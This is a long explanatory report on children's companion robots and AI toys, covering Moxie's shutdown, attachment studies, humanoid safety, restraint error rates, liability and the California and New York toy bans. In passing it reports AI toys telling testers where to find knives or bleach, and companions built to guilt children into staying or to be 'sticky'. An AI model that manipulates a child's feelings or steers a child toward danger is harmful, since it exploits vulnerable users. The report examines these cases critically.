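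- Marketers should not promise a friend who will always be there.
- Parents should limit the child's time with the robot, explain that it is not alive, arrange play with other children and help with grief.
- Government should oversee the industry, and some participants wanted it to support or even buy failing companies.

Yang and colleagues describe the first three as the architects of the bond and the last two as the child's guardians. They argue that a failure by one party makes another's job harder. For example, if an advertisement promises a permanent friend, a father who limits his son's time with the robot seems to be keeping friends apart. If the developers have no plan for the robot's shutdown, he must also handle the consequences at short notice.

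Democrats tended to blame the company and ask for laws or public support. Republicans put more blame on parents for letting their children become dependent on the robot, and suggested market solutions such as a subscription. Parents wrote about how to manage a child's relationship with a robot, while people without children often asked why anyone had bought one. The sample included only 14 Democrats and 16 Republicans, so these contrasts are suggestive at best.

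Opinion on keeping the service going was almost evenly split. Supporters wanted a last software update or code that families could run themselves. One participant objected that developers had programmed the robot to "more or less simulate death" when they could have restored some basic functions. Some opponents asked who would pay a bankrupt company's bills, while others thought the child's bond with the robot was unhealthy and the child was better off without it. Other participants compared the loss to the death of a pet, which a parent can use to teach a child about grief.

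The survey measured what onlookers thought was fair after they watched children cry, and its questions already described the children as suffering. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that affected families might have answered differently. They also claim that such a loss is far more traumatic for children than for adults, but their survey did not test this. The answers cannot show which duties would have spared a child any distress.

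### Taking a robot away for eight weeks

To get evidence about the children themselves, researchers have to compare those who lose a robot with those who keep it. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, with 40 autistic children aged five to nine in China. All of them already had a Qrobot, a talking, penguin-shaped desktop robot, but had used it for no more than three months. The researchers randomly chose 20 children to keep the robot and had the families of the other 20 put it out of sight for eight weeks, after which it could come back. They warned those parents that a child might be disappointed, and let families pause if the distress lasted.

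Parents filled in questionnaires about their child's anxiety, empathy and social motivation (how much the child seeks and enjoys company). The children answered questions about their own anxiety and took a test of how well they recognised emotions from pictures of people's eyes. The table gives average scores at the start and after eight weeks, when results were available for 19 children who kept the robot and 18 who did not.

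| Measure | Robot kept | Robot removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, parent's report (lower is better) | 37.8 to 32.6 | 40.4 to 40.2 |
| Anxiety and depression, child's report (lower is better) | 64.0 to 40.2 | 69.2 to 68.8 |
| Social motivation, parent's report (higher is better) | 35.1 to 30.2 | 32.8 to 41.2 |
| Recognising emotions, child's test (higher is better) | 13.8 to 13.3 | 13.8 to 16.6 |
| Empathy, parent's report (higher is better) | 37.4 to 34.9 | 34.8 to 40.6 |

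Children who kept the robot became less anxious, and one mother said her son's tantrums had shortened from over half an hour to about 20 minutes. But the children's scores for dealing with people stayed flat or fell. Another boy could answer the robot's questions about emotions correctly, yet seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried. In the other group, a boy began bringing picture books to his mother in the third week, and a girl fetched her blanket to cover her mother and told her to rest.

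The children who kept the Qrobot rated it 98 out of 100 on average for ease of use, but they did worse with people than the children who lost it. Engineers often describe such robots as a scaffold, on which a child practises social skills before using them with people. If the Qrobot had worked this way, the children who kept it should have done at least as well as the others. Meng and colleagues suggest that a predictable, undemanding partner may calm a child but give her less reason to practise with unpredictable humans.

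Extra attention from parents could also explain much of the improvement. Eleven of the 18 families without the robot said they now did more together, such as reading or playing outdoors, while nine reported more television or tablet use. Parents also knew whether the robot was there, which may have biased their answers about empathy and motivation. The emotion test is less open to this bias because the researchers scored it, and its results went in the same direction. The children who lost the robot had also had their diagnosis for longer on average, 21 months compared with 15, though adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

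The study had no comparison group of children who had never owned the robot, so nobody can tell whether the children gained something from it that they later used with people or just made up for lost practice. The differences are surprisingly large for such a small device, which is a good reason to repeat the study with more children.

Removing the robot did not make the children more anxious than before, but their anxiety did not fall as it did in the other group. One parent said that their child had asked a few times where the robot was and adapted after about a week. These reassuring results don't show that the Moxie owners overreacted, because the Qrobot parents were prepared, the robot was in the cupboard, and the families had spent at most three months with it, while some Moxie families had spent years with theirs.

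### A best friend within a week

A bond may form much faster than that. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) lent a small robot called Misty II to ten families with at least one child aged nine to twelve. The robot reminded the children what to take to school, asked about their day and told jokes. Early in the week, one child told it, "you're my new best friend", and compared it to a sibling who was not annoying.

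Most families used the robot less as the novelty wore off, and the jokes and dances lost their appeal first. Xu and colleagues were studying communication about school, so they did not measure the bond or follow the children after collecting the robot. A child who declares friendship after a few days may just be enthusiastic. One father was still worried. "That is one week," he said. He wanted to know the effects of a year with the robot, and of breaking the relationship, before his family tried it.

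Another parent in the study doubted that reminders on an ordinary screen would have worked as well, because her daughters would not have connected with it emotionally. Designers of robots like Moxie cannot simply leave the warmth out, because a child who feels nothing for a robot will soon ignore it, and it can then neither calm her nor teach her anything. But if she is fond enough of it to practise with it every day, she will miss it when it goes. This dilemma would exist even if the company were honest and the robot used no tricks, such as objecting when a child wants to stop playing.

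### DinoCompanion, a robot based on attachment theory

Some designers have tried to make the warmth itself safer. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DINOCOMPANION*, present a dinosaur-shaped robot whose language model they trained to act as a child's safe haven and secure base. They collected recordings of 128 children aged two to ten with their carers. Annotators rated possible replies for preference, from 1 to 7, and for risk to the child, from 0 to 4. Training then favoured replies with a high value of

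preference − λ₀(1 + u) × risk,

where λ₀ is the basic weight on risk, initially 0.45, and u measures how unsure the model is.

In an invented example, a child wants to go and play with a friend. The reply "Stay, I'll be lonely" has a preference rating of 6 and a risk rating of 2, while "Have fun, tell me later" has a preference rating of 5 and no risk. When the model's uncertainty, u, is 0, the clingy reply scores 6 − 0.9 = 5.1, so the model chooses it over the other reply, which scores 5. When u is 0.5, the clingy reply scores 4.65, so the model chooses the other one. Greater uncertainty makes the robot more cautious, as it does in the off-switch game. But whether the robot chooses the clingy reply when uncertainty is low depends on the weight its designers chose and on whether the annotators rated clinging as a risk at all.

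Wang and colleagues tested the model on annotated clips covering ten skills, such as recognising emotions, offering comfort and remembering earlier conversations. It averaged 57.2%, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o, one of the general models it outperformed, and 72.3% for human experts on a sample of the tasks. On the secure-base tasks it scored 73.0%, close to the experts' 78.4% but slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 75.3%. It scored 69.7% at detecting signs of insecure attachment, while the general model they had started from scored 78.0%. When they removed the penalty for risk, the average rose to 60.4% but risk detection fell sharply, so a higher average does not mean a safer robot.

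These scores measure how well a model's answers match specialists' judgements about short clips. Wang and colleagues report no trial in which children lived with the robot, so they cannot say whether a child would use it as a secure base, become dependent on it or spend less time with her parents. None of the ten skills covers preparing a child for the robot's departure. A child would probably find it harder to lose a robot with a better memory and a steadier character, and according to one of the design drawings, the product should have "strong stickiness".

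### Would the proposed remedies have helped Moxie's owners?

Advance notice is the simplest remedy. The final date for the servers came about seven weeks after the first reports of the shutdown, but Embodied had told parents to expect only days. Some children probably said goodbye in a hurry and then found the robot still working the next morning. Even a guaranteed month would have been more useful than a longer period that nobody could count on, but a company without money cannot easily promise to keep its servers running.

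A planned goodbye might have made better use of the time. Xu and colleagues want researchers to plan how a robot leaves a home as carefully as how it arrives, and one parent in the survey by Yang and colleagues suggested phasing the robot out and offering counselling. Moxie was well suited to this because it already set weekly missions, and in the last few it could have asked the child to teach a favourite game to a parent or a friend. Embodied would have had to write these missions before it ran out of money, ideally before it sold the first robot. The farewell that Heather filmed seems a poor model for a child, because a robot that says it loves someone just before it shuts down makes the loss feel more like a death.

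OpenMoxie shows that much of the robot could work without Embodied, so offline operation was realistic. Yang and colleagues propose building it in from the start, in layers: full conversation over the internet, a reduced version on the home network, and stored games and memories on the robot itself. Families could then let a child outgrow the robot at her own pace. They cite a four-year study of 19 families with a reading robot, in which 18 kept the robot charged and on display after the children had outgrown it. But offline operation would not help a child who is already too dependent on her robot, and after a closure no company remains to fix security flaws.

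To pay for the other remedies, Yang and colleagues suggest insurance or an escrow fund, which an independent party holds until it is needed. If running a Moxie cost $5 a month (an invented figure), six months of service would take $30 from a $799 sale. The fund would have to be protected from the company's creditors, or it would be lost along with the company's other assets. Full refunds would be impractical, because a company that set aside the whole price of every robot would have no money left to operate. A subscription offers less security than some survey participants hoped. One proposed $10 a month, but Embodied had planned at launch to charge $60 a month after the first year, and it still failed.

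The last remedy is to make the child need the robot less. Meng and colleagues recommend activities that require a parent or sibling, tasks that end with telling a person about them, and sessions that gradually get shorter, but they have not tested any of these. Moxie already had a few such features, including the missions about kindness and the limit on play. They did not prevent the scenes in the videos, though there might have been more without them. Gradual withdrawal also conflicts with charging a monthly fee, because the company loses a customer whenever a child stops needing the robot. Parents might do better to rent a robot for a fixed period of a few months and tell the child the return date on the first day.

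## Home robots that can touch, block or hold a child

A robot that is heavier than Moxie and has arms can knock a child over or pull her away from a hot oven. Moxie could do neither, although it could upset a child by shutting down. Jianghao Huo, who leads home-robot strategy at the Chinese vacuum-cleaner maker Dreame, estimates in The Business Times' *'My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix'* that humanoid robots are more than two or three years away from entering homes on a large scale. But at least one company already plans to test its robot in homes with children.

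### SeeLight S1 and the promise to freeze

In May 2026, the Chinese startup GigaAI unveiled the SeeLight S1, a robot with two arms and a wheeled base. Fast Company reports that in demonstrations the robot chopped vegetables, fried eggs and made a bed. According to eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots*, GigaAI claims that a "compliant control mechanism" immediately freezes the robot if it touches a child or a pet. Antena 3's *Roboții umanoizi care fac ouă ochiuri, spală rufe și fac curat* ("Humanoid robots that fry eggs, do laundry and clean") describes a different safeguard, which stops the robot when it detects a child or an animal nearby.

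A robot that stops only on contact has already hit the child, perhaps while holding a hot pan. One that stops whenever a child is near would be safer, but it would get little done around a toddler who likes to follow it. Stopping can also be the wrong response, such as when the gripper has closed on a child's finger and needs to open.

Ye Yun, the vice-president for research and development, also says in Yan (2026), *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial*, that the S1 keeps working until it finishes a task, even when someone deliberately disrupts it. He may have meant that it copes when people move things around. But a child who tugs at the laundry is also disrupting it, and the robot would have to recognise this as a reason to stop.

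Reports disagree about when families with children will get GigaAI's S1 robot. Fast Company wrote in May that the first 100 would go to employees' homes at the end of that month, and that free trials in Wuhan would follow in the first half of 2027. Shen and Du reported on 7 June that the first 100 had already entered household testing, and that homes with children would join in the third quarter of 2026 (*China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, 2026). A day later, Yan wrote that a free trial in 100 ordinary households would start in the third quarter. The company may have brought the Wuhan trial forward, or the reports may describe different stages of it. In June, Stuff looked for the S1 on GigaAI's website and found only a very similar robot called the Maker H01 (*Chinese robots to be deployed in households*, 2026).

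The S1 is slow. Shen and Du cite users who waited more than five minutes for such a robot to tidy four books and more than ten for it to fold one garment. It also sometimes spilled water when reaching for a mug. Slow arms hit less hard, but the robot could still scald a child by spilling hot tea.

### Sprout and NEO

The American startup Fauna Robotics introduced Sprout, a small walking humanoid, in January 2026. *Fauna Sprout* (Aldarondo, Pervan, Corbalan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot 1.07 metres tall that weighs 22.7 kilograms, with soft outer panels, few places where a finger could get pinched, and joints that give way when pushed. Software limits the grip at its fingertips to 12 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a 1.2-kilogram weight. A separate safety system with its own processors can enforce limits even if the main software fails. Aldarondo and colleagues work for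 Fauna, and they present these features as reasons to expect less harm, not as results of injury tests.

The Independent's *Not ready for robots in homes?* reports that the robot Sprout nearly tripped during a demonstration. It turned sharply to avoid a person and caught its foot on a table wheel that was too low for its cameras to detect. The cameras could miss a crawling baby's hand for the same reason.

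Sprout costs $50,000, and Fauna sells it to research laboratories and other developers, not to families. Amazon bought the company in March, according to the Associated Press's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026). By November, Amazon was rebuilding its home-robot effort around Fauna, according to an industry newsletter cited in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

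NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, is heavier and much stronger. According to The Robot Report, it weighs 29.9 kilograms and can lift 69.8 kilograms. 1X claims NEO has a cushioned body and "entirely pinch proof" joints.

GigaAI's promise that its robot will freeze applies specifically to children and pets, whereas Fauna and 1X describe robots meant to be gentle with everyone. Fauna expects children to touch Sprout, since a photograph in its paper shows a child's hand squeezing the robot. According to The Robot Report, Fauna chose Sprout's size partly to avoid intimidating children. A child who finds a robot friendly will come closer to it, so a design that makes collisions gentler may also make them more likely.

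### How hard a robot hits, and how soon it can stop

A moving robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. At 1 metre per second, a slow walk, a 22-kilogram robot has 11 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar that has fallen just over a metre. A 60-kilogram robot at the same speed has 30 joules. At 2 metres per second, the lighter robot would have 44 joules, more than the heavier one has at a slow walk.

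The harm also depends on what hits the child and whether the child can move back. Foam spreads the force over a larger area and a longer time than a metal finger does. A child against a wall absorbs more of the blow than one who has room to stumble backwards.

A fall releases far more energy than a bump. If the 22-kilogram robot's centre of mass is half a metre above the floor, a fall releases up to about 110 joules, ten times the energy it carries at a slow walk. A 60-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres would release about 530 joules. Only part of this energy would reach a child underneath, but it explains the concern of Fauna's chief executive, Rob Cochran. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by The Independent, that if one of the usual heavy humanoids fell on someone, "it'd be a real problem". The S1's wheeled base should make it less likely to fall than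 a robot on legs, but the wheels could still run over a child's foot.

A robot also takes time to stop. At 1 metre per second, a robot that needs 0.1 seconds to react travels 10 centimetres before it starts to brake. Sprout recalculates its local path ten times a second, so this delay is realistic for steering round an obstacle, although its safety system may respond sooner. If the robot then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs another 25 centimetres to stop. A toddler running towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 centimetres during the reaction delay alone. A robot that keeps half a metre away from a child who is standing still may therefore be too close to one who is running.

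### A broken finger and a kick in the stomach

The best-known case of a robot injuring a child happened in July 2022, when a stationary chess-playing robot arm broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at a tournament in Moscow. The boy made his move before the arm had finished its turn, and it clamped his finger until adults freed him. A chess official said that the boy had apparently broken the safety rules by not waiting. But the arm's designers should have expected that a seven-year-old might play too soon.

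*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reported in June that a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, had kicked a kindergarten boy at an amusement park in Xinjiang. The robot was performing martial arts, and the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick. He crouched in pain but reportedly had no serious injury. According to Lim, another G1 had injured a child in March at a festival in Shanxi Province when it swung its arm during a dance.

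Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". If so, a routine that took no account of a child stepping into the robot's path was enough to cause the accident without a malfunction. These incidents show that young children will walk up to a moving robot and that the people in charge may not keep them away. But housework does not typically involve a performing robot's kicks and spins, and the incidents give no indication of how often home robots would hurt children.

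ISO 13482, the 2014 international safety standard for personal care robots, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to reduce the risks. They should first make the design itself safer, then add protective devices such as sensors, and, as a last resort, warn users about any remaining risk. In Moscow, however, a warning to "wait for the robot to finish" was a central protection. The standard excludes robot toys, which come under toy law. The discussion of the California and New York bans covers the gaps in that law.

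The 2014 standard sets no numerical limit on how hard a robot may strike or squeeze a child. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, does set force limits, but they draw on tests of pain in adult volunteers. It allows a steady force of up to 110 newtons on a worker's abdomen. Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons, which would be within that limit, but cites experts who say such a kick could injure a young child's internal organs. A kick and a steady push are not directly comparable, but a robot that meets an adult limit could still be dangerous to a child.

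### Matches, traffic and doughnuts

Some contact would be deliberate. In 2010, Sharkey and Sharkey imagined a robot that can recognise the danger areas in a home and warns a child who is climbing on furniture in order to jump off. They reasoned that if it can predict danger, designers could also let it take matches out of her hands, stand between her and a fire, or restrain her from "a dangerous or naughty action". They feared that this would lead to "authoritarian robotics". That could easily happen if robots restrain children for being naughty. Anyone nearby may have to grab a child who is in danger, but her parents should decide what counts as naughty and what to do about it.

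Their three best-known cases differ in how much time the robot has. If a child runs towards heavy traffic, she could die within seconds, and no parent can answer a message that quickly. If she picks up a box of matches, the robot may have time to call her father, and it can take the box without gripping her. It may also have misunderstood, because she could be bringing him the matches for a birthday cake. If she eats a doughnut, the robot can safely wait until evening to tell her mother.

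Stopping a child from running into traffic is the best argument for letting a robot hold her, but it is also the hardest case physically. An 18-kilogram child, a typical weight for a five-year-old, has 36 joules of kinetic energy when she runs at 2 metres per second. To stop her within half a metre, the robot must pull with an average force of 72 newtons. Sprout's fingertips can squeeze with only 12 newtons, which helps make it safe to play with but means it would probably lose hold of her. NEO's lifting capacity suggests it might be strong enough, but a robot with that strength could also bruise her arm or pull her over.

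The robot has four main ways to respond.

| Response | If the danger is real | If the robot is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the child | Helps only if she listens in time | Annoys her, and teaches her to ignore warnings |
| Call an adult | Brings in better judgement, but may take too long | Interrupts the adult, who may start ignoring the calls |
| Block the way | Can work without gripping her, but she may dodge | May shut her in or make her run into the robot |
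| Hold the child | Can stop her when there is no time for anything else | Frightens her and may injure her if she struggles |

A robot can warn a child and call an adult at the same time, and neither requires force. Blocking suits a fixed danger such as a fire, where the robot can get into position before the child arrives. Holding is hard to justify unless serious harm is seconds away and nothing gentler will work, and the robot should let go as soon as the danger passes. If the robot's battery fails while it is blocking or holding a child, she should not be trapped.

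If GigaAI's S1 really freezes whenever it touches a child, it cannot hold a child or pull one back from the road. This safeguard is reasonable for a robot that still spills water, provided parents know it cannot rescue their child.

A robot can also create the danger. The S1 takes spoken commands, and a four-year-old can ask it for the matches as easily as her mother can. In 2026, toys built on language models told testers where to find knives or bleach, and a robot with arms might fetch them. A robot needs much less certainty to refuse such a request than to grab a child, because a mistaken refusal only means somebody else has to get the matches.

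### Ten mistakes for every real danger

Shen and Du cite Li Yonglu, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who says robots still struggle with judgement and reasoning. But even a robot with excellent judgement would often be wrong when it intervened, because most of what a child does is safe.

Suppose a robot judges 1,000 situations a day, one of which is dangerous. It detects 99% of dangerous situations and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. These figures are invented and favorable to the robot.

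- On average it detects 0.99 real dangers a day.
- It also raises 0.01 × 999, or about 10, false alarms a day.

The robot therefore intervenes wrongly about ten times for each real danger, and only 9% of its interventions are justified. It also misses a real danger about once every 100 days. For 90% of its interventions to be justified, it could intervene wrongly in only about one in 9,000 safe situations.

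An error rate that is only a nuisance when a robot gives warnings can be intolerable when it grabs a child. Ten needless grabs a day would be frightening, and each would carry some risk of injury. Some children might also experience far more mistakes than average, for example if a robot misread the same game every afternoon.

Frequent false alarms do not by themselves make restraint wrong, because preventing one death may justify many unnecessary grabs. Parents also grab children who turn out to be safe, and any sensible adult would take hold of a child who had a 9% chance of being hit by a car. But a robot that applies this reasoning to every stair, swing and swimming pool will hardly let the child move. To avoid that, its designers have to count lost freedom as a harm, which Gemma's instruction to M3GAN did not do.

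A better design would require stronger evidence for more forceful responses. The robot could keep the loose setting for warnings and use a much stricter one for holding. Suppose the strict setting mistakes one safe situation in 100,000 for an emergency and detects 60% of real emergencies. If one life-threatening emergency occurs in a year of 365,000 judged situations, the robot will wrongly hold the child three or four times that year and have a 60% chance of holding her in the emergency. Because emergencies are so rare, that is about six mistakes for each rescue, but many parents would accept a few brief mistakes for a good chance of saving their child's life.

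Parents can make that choice only if they know both error rates, which demonstrations do not reveal. Engineers could estimate the false-alarm rate by having the robot record when it would have intervened while a parent supervises, then asking specialists to review the recordings. Measuring how many real dangers the robot misses is harder, because nobody can let children run into traffic as a test. Engineers would have to rely on simulations, child-sized dummies and past near misses, all of which may differ from the next real emergency.

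### Who answers for a wrong choice

A robot cannot bear legal responsibility for hurting a child, so people must. Sharkey and Sharkey mainly discuss the law on neglect and psychological harm, but some of their discussion also applies to physical injury. They note that parents in Britain remain legally responsible for a child's safety when they leave her with a babysitter under 16. Parents who leave a child with a robot should presumably keep at least as much responsibility.

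Sharkey and Sharkey also describe a British case from 2004 in which two parents went to work and left their 16-month-old alone for up to three hours, on about three occasions. The court found no evidence of physical harm but sentenced both parents to two years in prison for neglect. Sharkey and Sharkey thought a prosecution would have been much harder if the parents had been in another room with a baby monitor, and they expected the same if the parents had been a couple of minutes away with a robot that could monitor the child and alert them. A court might then treat the robot as adequate supervision before anyone had shown that it could recognise danger reliably.

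Responsibility for a faulty robot should fall mainly on its manufacturer. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. An injured person generally has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The injury is obvious if a robot breaks a child's wrist while holding her, but if it fails to hold her and a car hits her, the family has to show that the robot should have acted. A manufacturer that worries mainly about lawsuits may therefore prefer a robot that never touches children, even if its advertisements suggest that the robot watches over them.

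Other people may share the blame. Sprout's buyers can replace parts of its software, including the program that steers it, so a collision might be the fault of a developer outside Fauna. Remote operators may also be responsible. Fast Company describes a San Francisco startup, Gatsby, whose cleaning robot passes difficult jobs to a remote operator, and 1X advertises that owners can pilot NEO from anywhere in the world. If such a robot grabs a child, her parents need to know whether the software or a person moved its arm. A stranger operating the robot should not be able to override the limits on touching her.

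Investigators would need a record of what the robot sensed, how its software interpreted that data, and who or what was controlling it, because the only witness might be a three-year-old. Aldarondo and colleagues describe a logging system for Sprout that can record sensor data and events together and replay them later. Home robots should keep a recording of at least the minutes before any forceful contact, in a form that the manufacturer cannot alter, and parents should be able to give it to an independent investigator.

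## The California and New York bans on AI companion toys

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on 10 September 2026 that banned the sale of AI companion toys in California for four years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban for New York on 24 November at a toy shop in Harlem. Neither law sets standards that a companion toy could meet to stay on sale, so whether a toy can be sold depends largely on whether the law's definition covers it.

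California's Senate Bill 867 covers any toy with a "companion chatbot". The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines this as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots* (2026) records that the bill at first covered toys for children aged 12 or under, and that by April the limit had risen to under 18. Lawmakers later lowered it to under 16.

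New York's law, in the version published by the New York State Senate (2026), bans any children's toy with a built-in or integrated "AI companion". It uses the federal definition of a children's toy, which covers products designed or intended for children aged 12 or under.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |
| Expires | 1 January 2031 | February 2032 |
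| Age of intended users | Under 16 | 12 or under |
| Who can sue | A person injured by a violation | The state attorney general |
| What the court can order | An end to the violation; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; legal fees | An end to the violation; a penalty of up to $15,000 a day per violation |

New York does not require proof that anyone was hurt, so a company that kept one illegal toy bear on sale for 30 days could owe up to $450,000 even if no child had ever spoken to it. California requires that someone suffered an injury, and the courts would have to decide whether paying for an illegal toy counts as one. If it does, and each sale is a separate violation, 450 buyers could claim a total of $450,000.

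New York's ban applies to every person and firm, but the attorney general can use the new powers only against an "operator", meaning someone who "operates or provides" an AI companion in a toy. The company that runs the chatbot is clearly an operator. A shop that sells the toy might argue that it is not, since the law elsewhere lists operators and sellers separately. The attorney general could reply that selling the toy counts as providing the companion. FOX 5 NY's *Hochul signs 5-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* reported that it was unclear whether or how officials would inspect toy shops.

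### What counts as an AI companion in New York

New York's toy law takes its definition of an AI companion from a 2025 law on chatbots for users of any age. According to the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, the 2025 law requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The office gave chatbots posing as a friend or a romantic partner as examples of AI companions. Toys that fall outside the definition can stay on sale, just as chatbots outside it are exempt from the 2025 law's duties.

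The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human or human-like relationship by doing three things. The three are joined by "and", so a toy must do all of them to meet the definition.

The system must keep information about "prior interactions or user sessions" and about the user's preferences, and use it to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged. A toy bear that asks on Tuesday about the rabbit a child mentioned on Monday clearly does this. A toy that keeps no data after it is switched off is a harder case, because its language model still uses what the child said five minutes earlier, which could count as a prior interaction.

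To fall under the ban, a toy must also ask about feelings without being prompted. "Were you lonely at nursery today?" would qualify if the child had been talking about dinosaurs, but "Don't go, I'll miss you" would not, because it is a statement. The sad replies that testers heard from Miko 3 when they tried to leave would therefore not qualify, although they put more pressure on a child than most questions do. A maker could try to avoid the ban by instructing the model never to ask how a child feels.

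Finally, it must keep up a conversation about matters personal to the user, such as a best friend, and not just run a quiz about planets. Most toys that converse freely will probably meet this test, since small children talk about their own lives even when the toy was built to discuss something else.

A maker could also argue that it never designed the toy to simulate a relationship, and that the language model produced the questions on its own. This would be hard to believe if the maker had promised a best friend on the box. The argument is weaker under California's definition, which depends on what the chatbot is capable of.

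### Six products under the two laws

The table applies both definitions to six kinds of product. No court has yet interpreted either ban, so the uncertain entries are only a reading of the text.

| Product | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Bear that remembers the child and asks about her feelings | Banned | Banned |
| Doll with recorded phrases | Allowed | Allowed |
| Robot that only obeys voice commands | Allowed | Allowed |
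| Toy that chats but forgets | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Companion app on a tablet | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Household humanoid that talks | Probably outside the ban | Depends on its design and marketing |

The bear meets all three of New York's requirements if it also talks with the child about her life. The doll meets none, as ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years* confirms. The obedient robot understands speech but doesn't act as a friend. California also exempts stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship or give replies likely to stir a user's emotions.

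California's definition of a companion chatbot leaves unclear whether the ban covers a toy with no memory. Under the definition, a companion chatbot can meet social needs, "including by" having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. If the ability to sustain a relationship is a requirement, a toy with no memory is probably legal. If it is only an example of how a chatbot can meet social needs, a warm and talkative toy may be illegal even if it remembers nothing about the child.

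A tablet app may be the same chatbot as the one in the bear, but an app is not a physical product and an ordinary tablet is not a toy, so the app falls under other new laws. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* describes a New York law, signed on 28 October, that bars chatbots from posing as a minor's friend, asking unprompted emotional questions or bringing up personal details from past chats. Penalties reach $25,000 per violation. In California, "Adam's Law" requires companion chatbot operators to commission independent child-safety audits and assess risks every year, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The toy bans are more likely to cover an app that talks through a paired toy. New York's ban covers a companion "integrated with" a toy, and National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software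 Behavior Into Product Safety* advises companies to check paired apps too.

A household humanoid built to fold laundry could meet New York's full definition of an AI companion and still be legal, because it is not a children's toy. Its maker could also rely on an exemption for systems designed and marketed mainly for "efficiency improvements". In California, an advertisement showing the robot playing hide-and-seek with a six-year-old might be enough to make it a toy. Both laws could cover a small humanoid sold mainly as a child's playmate, such as iPal.

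### The harms the bans reach

In a statement quoted in News' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for 5 years over child safety* (2026), Hochul justified the ban by saying she was concerned that chatbots "disguised as toys" could expose children to inappropriate conversations, manipulate their feelings and put their privacy at risk. The definition best fits the concern about manipulation, because memory, questions about feelings and personal talk could make a toy seem like a friend. A toy without these features is less likely to foster misaligned attachment.

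The legal definition of a companion toy is poorly suited to preventing inappropriate conversation. In New York, a toy that tells a three-year-old where to find the knives could remain legal if it doesn't remember her, while a bear that remembers her and never says anything unsuitable would be banned. National Law Review points out that content filters, parental controls and time limits do not make a covered toy legal in California either. The maker has to change the toy until it no longer fits the definition. FoloToy repaired its Kumma bear after bad test results, but under these laws such repairs would not make the bear legal if it still acts as a companion.

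This approach is reasonable because it is easier to check whether a toy remembers a child from one day to the next than whether its filter still works. A filter that works in the shop may fail after half an hour or after the next software update, and a parent can't see it fail.

The bans protect privacy only partly. A toy with no lasting memory has less need to store a child's secrets, but the bans do not stop a legal toy from listening all day or taking photographs. They also do not limit how hard a robot may bump into a child. Ordinary toy-safety law deals with dangers such as toxic substances and choking, and neither it nor the bans were written for a toy that moves and decides what to do next.

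The bans also don't cover toys that families already own. Both restrict making and selling, and neither orders a company to switch off its servers. But a small company that loses its customers in two large states might close, and neither law requires a plan for that. Its toys could then stop working, as Moxie nearly did.

### The argument for stopping sales

Supporters want sellers to show that the toys are safe before children use them. *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), from the office of the New York bill's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, argues that the toys have not been proven safe for children at their most vulnerable stages of development. No study has followed children who live with such toys for a year or more, so nobody has shown that the toys are safe or that they do lasting harm.

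The disagreement is about what to do in the meantime. Nobody demands a trial before a company sells an ordinary teddy bear. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored California's bill, argued that talking toys are different because young children often credit conversational AI with human-like knowledge and authority, and may follow its advice even when that advice is harmful. Its submission is quoted in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867* (2026). Banning toys that turn out to be harmless would deprive children of a product that most of them never had, but if the toys turn out to slow social development, children who used them can't get back the years in which they should have been learning to get on with people.

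Another argument concerns consent. The committee quotes an essay in MIT Technology Review about whether people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with an AI when many of them have nothing else. The essay was mainly about adults. A four-year-old cannot give such consent, so her parents decide for her, as they do about nurseries and vaccinations. Parents can visit a nursery and talk to the staff, but they cannot find out in a shop what a toy will say after forty minutes of use.

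Newsom made a broader version of this point when he signed California's ban along with 12 other laws on children and technology. "Parents can't compete" with engineering and algorithms, he said, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). The Office of Senator Andrew Gounardes similarly says chatbot toys use the same addictive techniques, including virtual currencies and paywalled content, as many other digital products.

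The argument from consent is strongest for the youngest children and weak for a 15-year-old. California will let a 15-year-old talk to a companion app, with safeguards, but no company may sell them the same chatbot inside a toy made for their age group. Both states have gone further than even Common Sense Media, one of the toys' main critics, which advises families to avoid them only up to age five and to use caution from six to 12.

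### The argument against, and the missing study

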